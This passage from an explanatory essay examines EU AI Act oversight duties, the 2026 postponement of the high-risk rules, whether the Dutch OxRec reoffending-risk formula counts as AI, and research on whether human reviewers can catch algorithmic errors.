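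According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design systems so that humans can oversee them. The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. In Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest standard, since someone can know about the bias and still give in to it.

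Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

Someone given these powers would still have struggled to spot OxRec's swapped formulas from a single case. The Act's duties for developers are more relevant to that fault because they cover testing, accuracy, technical documentation and risk management. The Dutch probation services had their own software built, so they would probably have a developer's duties as well as a user's.

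### Postponed until 2027 and 2030

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the necessary technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules for tools that predict reoffending | Date |
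|---|---|
| Ban on predictions based solely on profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk rules for new tools | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for tools that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

The 2030 date applies only if the design of an existing tool stays largely the same. A significant change after 2 December 2027 brings the tool under the rules immediately. If the Dutch services bring back a repaired OxRec in early 2027 and then leave it unchanged, they have until August 2030 to comply. Retraining it on Dutch records in 2028 would probably count as a significant change, and they would then have to comply at once. The inspectorate recommends periodic retraining, but this timetable gives an agency a reason to put it off.

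The Act's duty to train staff already applies, though the amendment weakened it. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The inspectorate had found that Dutch officers did not learn enough about OxRec to recognise when its results were less reliable. The new wording would make it harder to argue that such training breaks the law.

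### Is a simple formula "AI"?

These rules apply to OxRec only if it is an AI system. The probation services said it was not, because it does not keep learning or adjust itself while in use. The inspectorate replied that, under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after its introduction but does not have to.

The definition requires a system to infer from its inputs how to generate an output, such as a prediction. The inspectorate found that OxRec meets this test because its developers estimated the weights from the records of Swedish prisoners whose later offending was known. It regarded this as supervised machine learning, the standard method of training a model on cases with known outcomes. It decided that the three tools for sex offenders were not AI, because people had devised their scoring rules.

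In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) agree with the inspectorate that a system can be AI without continuing to learn. But they consider it uncertain whether OxRec makes inferences in the Act's sense, and they discuss two arguments that it does not.

The European Commission's guidelines exclude very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt that this exclusion covers OxRec, because no simple rule of thumb would reproduce its results.

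The other argument is that OxRec uses ordinary statistics rather than machine learning. Its developers used Cox regression, a method from the 1970s for estimating how long patients survive. Researchers choose the facts and decide how to combine them, and the computer estimates only the weights. A neural network can also discover combinations that nobody specified, such as a separate risk group of young people with many convictions. But the line between statistics and machine learning is not so clear. Naive Bayes, a common method for filtering spam, also estimates only weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists routinely call it machine learning.

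Bijlsma and colleagues note that researchers often distinguish statistics, which is used to explain relationships, from machine learning, which is used to predict new cases. By that standard, OxRec belongs with machine learning. They also find the inspectorate's reason for excluding the three sex-offender tools unconvincing, because those tools are also based on statistical research. The Act's exception for rules written by people seems meant for simple operations, such as filtering a customer database. Staff can complete some risk tools on paper, and, oddly, a paper form cannot be an AI system because the definition requires a machine.

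They conclude that both readings cause problems. A broad reading could turn the AI Act into a law on statistics, with effects on education, banking and medicine that nobody has worked out. A narrow reading would exclude scores that can affect a person's liberty, although the Act expressly lists such uses as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines favour the broad reading but are not binding, so the Court of Justice will have to decide. Until then, regulators in the 27 member states may reach different answers.

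The broad reading of "AI" seems better for criminal justice. The strictest duties apply only to uses on the high-risk list, so calling a formula AI would not by itself burden every school or hospital that uses statistics. The dangers also have little to do with how a formula was developed. Software can mix up two formulas whether a computer estimated their weights or a committee chose them. An agency that wants to prevent such faults should test every risk tool, however the law classifies it.

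### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The probation services' obligations may depend on how the courts define AI. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) questions whether rules on human oversight work at all. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or adopted laws, eight sets of official guidance, and ten documents about criminal risk assessments or Allegheny County's screening tool.

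Green found that these policies assume people can correct algorithms but seldom cite evidence for this. When the policies do refer to research, they usually mention people's tendency to rely too much on an algorithm's advice. Green concludes that the vast majority of studies suggest people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require.

Green argues that a rule that fails in this way can also do harm by making a flawed tool seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who accepted the score. In Loomis, for example, the Wisconsin court acknowledged serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use, partly because judges could weigh the score against other information.

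Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages, rather than leaving decisions to algorithms or banning them from government. An agency must first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. It must then publish this justification, and may use the tool only after public review and approval. If a tool is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable.

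Many existing tools would have trouble meeting this standard. In Dane County, judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment did not make significantly better decisions than judges who didn't see it, and researchers found no detectable gain in public safety from Virginia's sentencing tool. The trial in Larimer County, Colorado, is closer to the evidence Green wants, because it measured how a tool changed workers' decisions and what happened to children.

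### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people can prevent an AI system from discriminating. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair.

The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system's advice as the fair system's. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination when the advice was discriminatory. When the advice was fair, the participants' decisions were less biased by gender, though still affected by their own prejudices.

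In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that some may not have seen preventing discrimination as their task. The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The experiment supports Green on discrimination, which is especially hard to detect one case at a time. A recommendation to reject one woman may be justified, and discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions about men and women. An auditor with all the recommendations could make that comparison in minutes. The experiment provides less evidence about errors that a reviewer can check, such as a false conviction on a criminal record. Allegheny County's screeners could read family histories, and their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the faulty ones on their screens.

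### Giving reviewers more power and information

Some researchers accept much of Green's evidence but think human oversight can work if organisations design it properly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework developed from a 2025 seminar of specialists in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so assigning a reviewer is not enough.

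Under this framework, a reviewer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. The organisation must assign the task explicitly, train the reviewer, and provide time, resources and a way to reach the people who can change the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

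They also divide oversight into at least three layers. In a probation service, an officer would check individual scores as they appear, while developers would look for patterns across many cases and correct the system. Compliance staff would make sure everyone follows the law. The Dutch services lacked the layer of review across cases, where OxRec's swapped formulas would have been easiest to notice.

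The framework is more specific than Article 14, but it is still a proposal. Gaube and colleagues apply their template to several fields but do not test whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. Their approach also resembles Green's, because two of its three layers examine the system instead of individual predictions.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that regulators can see whether an organisation has appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer could overturn a wrong result. He also argues that this ability declines when a system performs well, presumably because reviewers rarely have to use it. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, although their medical training should have prepared them to challenge the results.

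An agency could measure how well its officers catch errors by changing a fact or a score in some closed cases and asking officers to review the files. If they noticed 30 of 100 planted errors, the agency would know that it could not rely on them to catch such errors. The same test could show whether officers caught more when given more time or a list of the facts behind each score. It would not show whether officers can tell when a correct probability will be followed by a surprising outcome. To measure that, the agency would have to record overrides and compare them with later events.

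Human involvement can also be justified for reasons other than accuracy. A person who faces prison or the removal of a child may reasonably want to explain their situation to someone who can respond. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances need human judgment. These are good reasons to keep a judge or caseworker in charge of the decision, but they do not show that the judge or caseworker can check the tool.

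### What institutions can do

Institutional oversight needs a body with access to the tool and the expertise to examine it. Green's proposal focuses on approval before adoption, which would not have been enough for OxRec. The probation services had a published validation study and could probably have justified the formula, but the error was in the software. Someone also needed to test the finished program and retest it after every change.

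An inspectorate can audit a risk-prediction algorithm because it can demand code and documents and question staff. The Dutch inspectorate did not do so until seven years after OxRec was introduced, but it then asked the probation services to report every six months on how they were carrying out its recommendations. A draft Dutch law would make the data protection authority responsible for supervising high-risk AI, according to Bijlsma and colleagues. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents about a system through the supervising authority, so they need not rely on what the agency using the system chooses to publish.

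Journalists, researchers and defendants can learn from a public algorithm register that a tool exists. The Dutch services had not registered OxRec when the inspectorate examined it, although they had used it since 2018. The EU will have a database of high-risk systems, but the public will not be able to see the section for law enforcement tools. Registration also does not verify the software, since an entry can describe the right formula while the software uses another. An entry would be more useful if it included the date and results of the latest software test, the current version number and a contact for reporting errors.

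Independent validation should cover the software, the data and the outcomes separately. PATTERN's yearly reviews show that a legal duty can lead to important corrections, but that reviews can fall behind when nobody enforces the timetable. A validator can also test for discrimination, but this often requires ethnicity data that agencies are reluctant to collect. The 2026 amendment allows but does not require agencies to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

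Existing legal checks may miss the tool. The GDPR required the Dutch services to assess the privacy risks of their risk tools. Their assessment covered the advisory process as a whole but did not mention the algorithms. The AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The amendment lets them refer to an existing privacy assessment where it covers the same issues, but this saves work only if that assessment deals with the tool.

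Someone must also have the power to suspend a tool, and a workable alternative must be ready. The Dutch services at first resisted suspending OxRec, but later replaced it with the structured questionnaire and a second person's review. Before introducing a tool, an agency should prepare a similar fallback and decide which faults require suspension. A mismatch between the software and the published formula should be one of them, because it can affect every case and an agency can confirm it without waiting for outcomes.

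People who receive a wrong score need to be told and given a corrected one. The AI Act will give them a right to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions, but an explanation doesn't correct the score. The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and generally requires the organisation to tell anyone who received the old data. Agencies could apply the same principle to risk scores. When staff correct a fact, they would rerun the tool and send the new result to everyone who had the old one, including prosecutors and the parole board. When an inspector finds a software fault, the agency would recalculate all stored cases and notify the people whose category changes. If a wrong score may have influenced a decision that still affects someone, a court or parole board should reconsider the decision without requiring the person to prove that the score made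 the difference.
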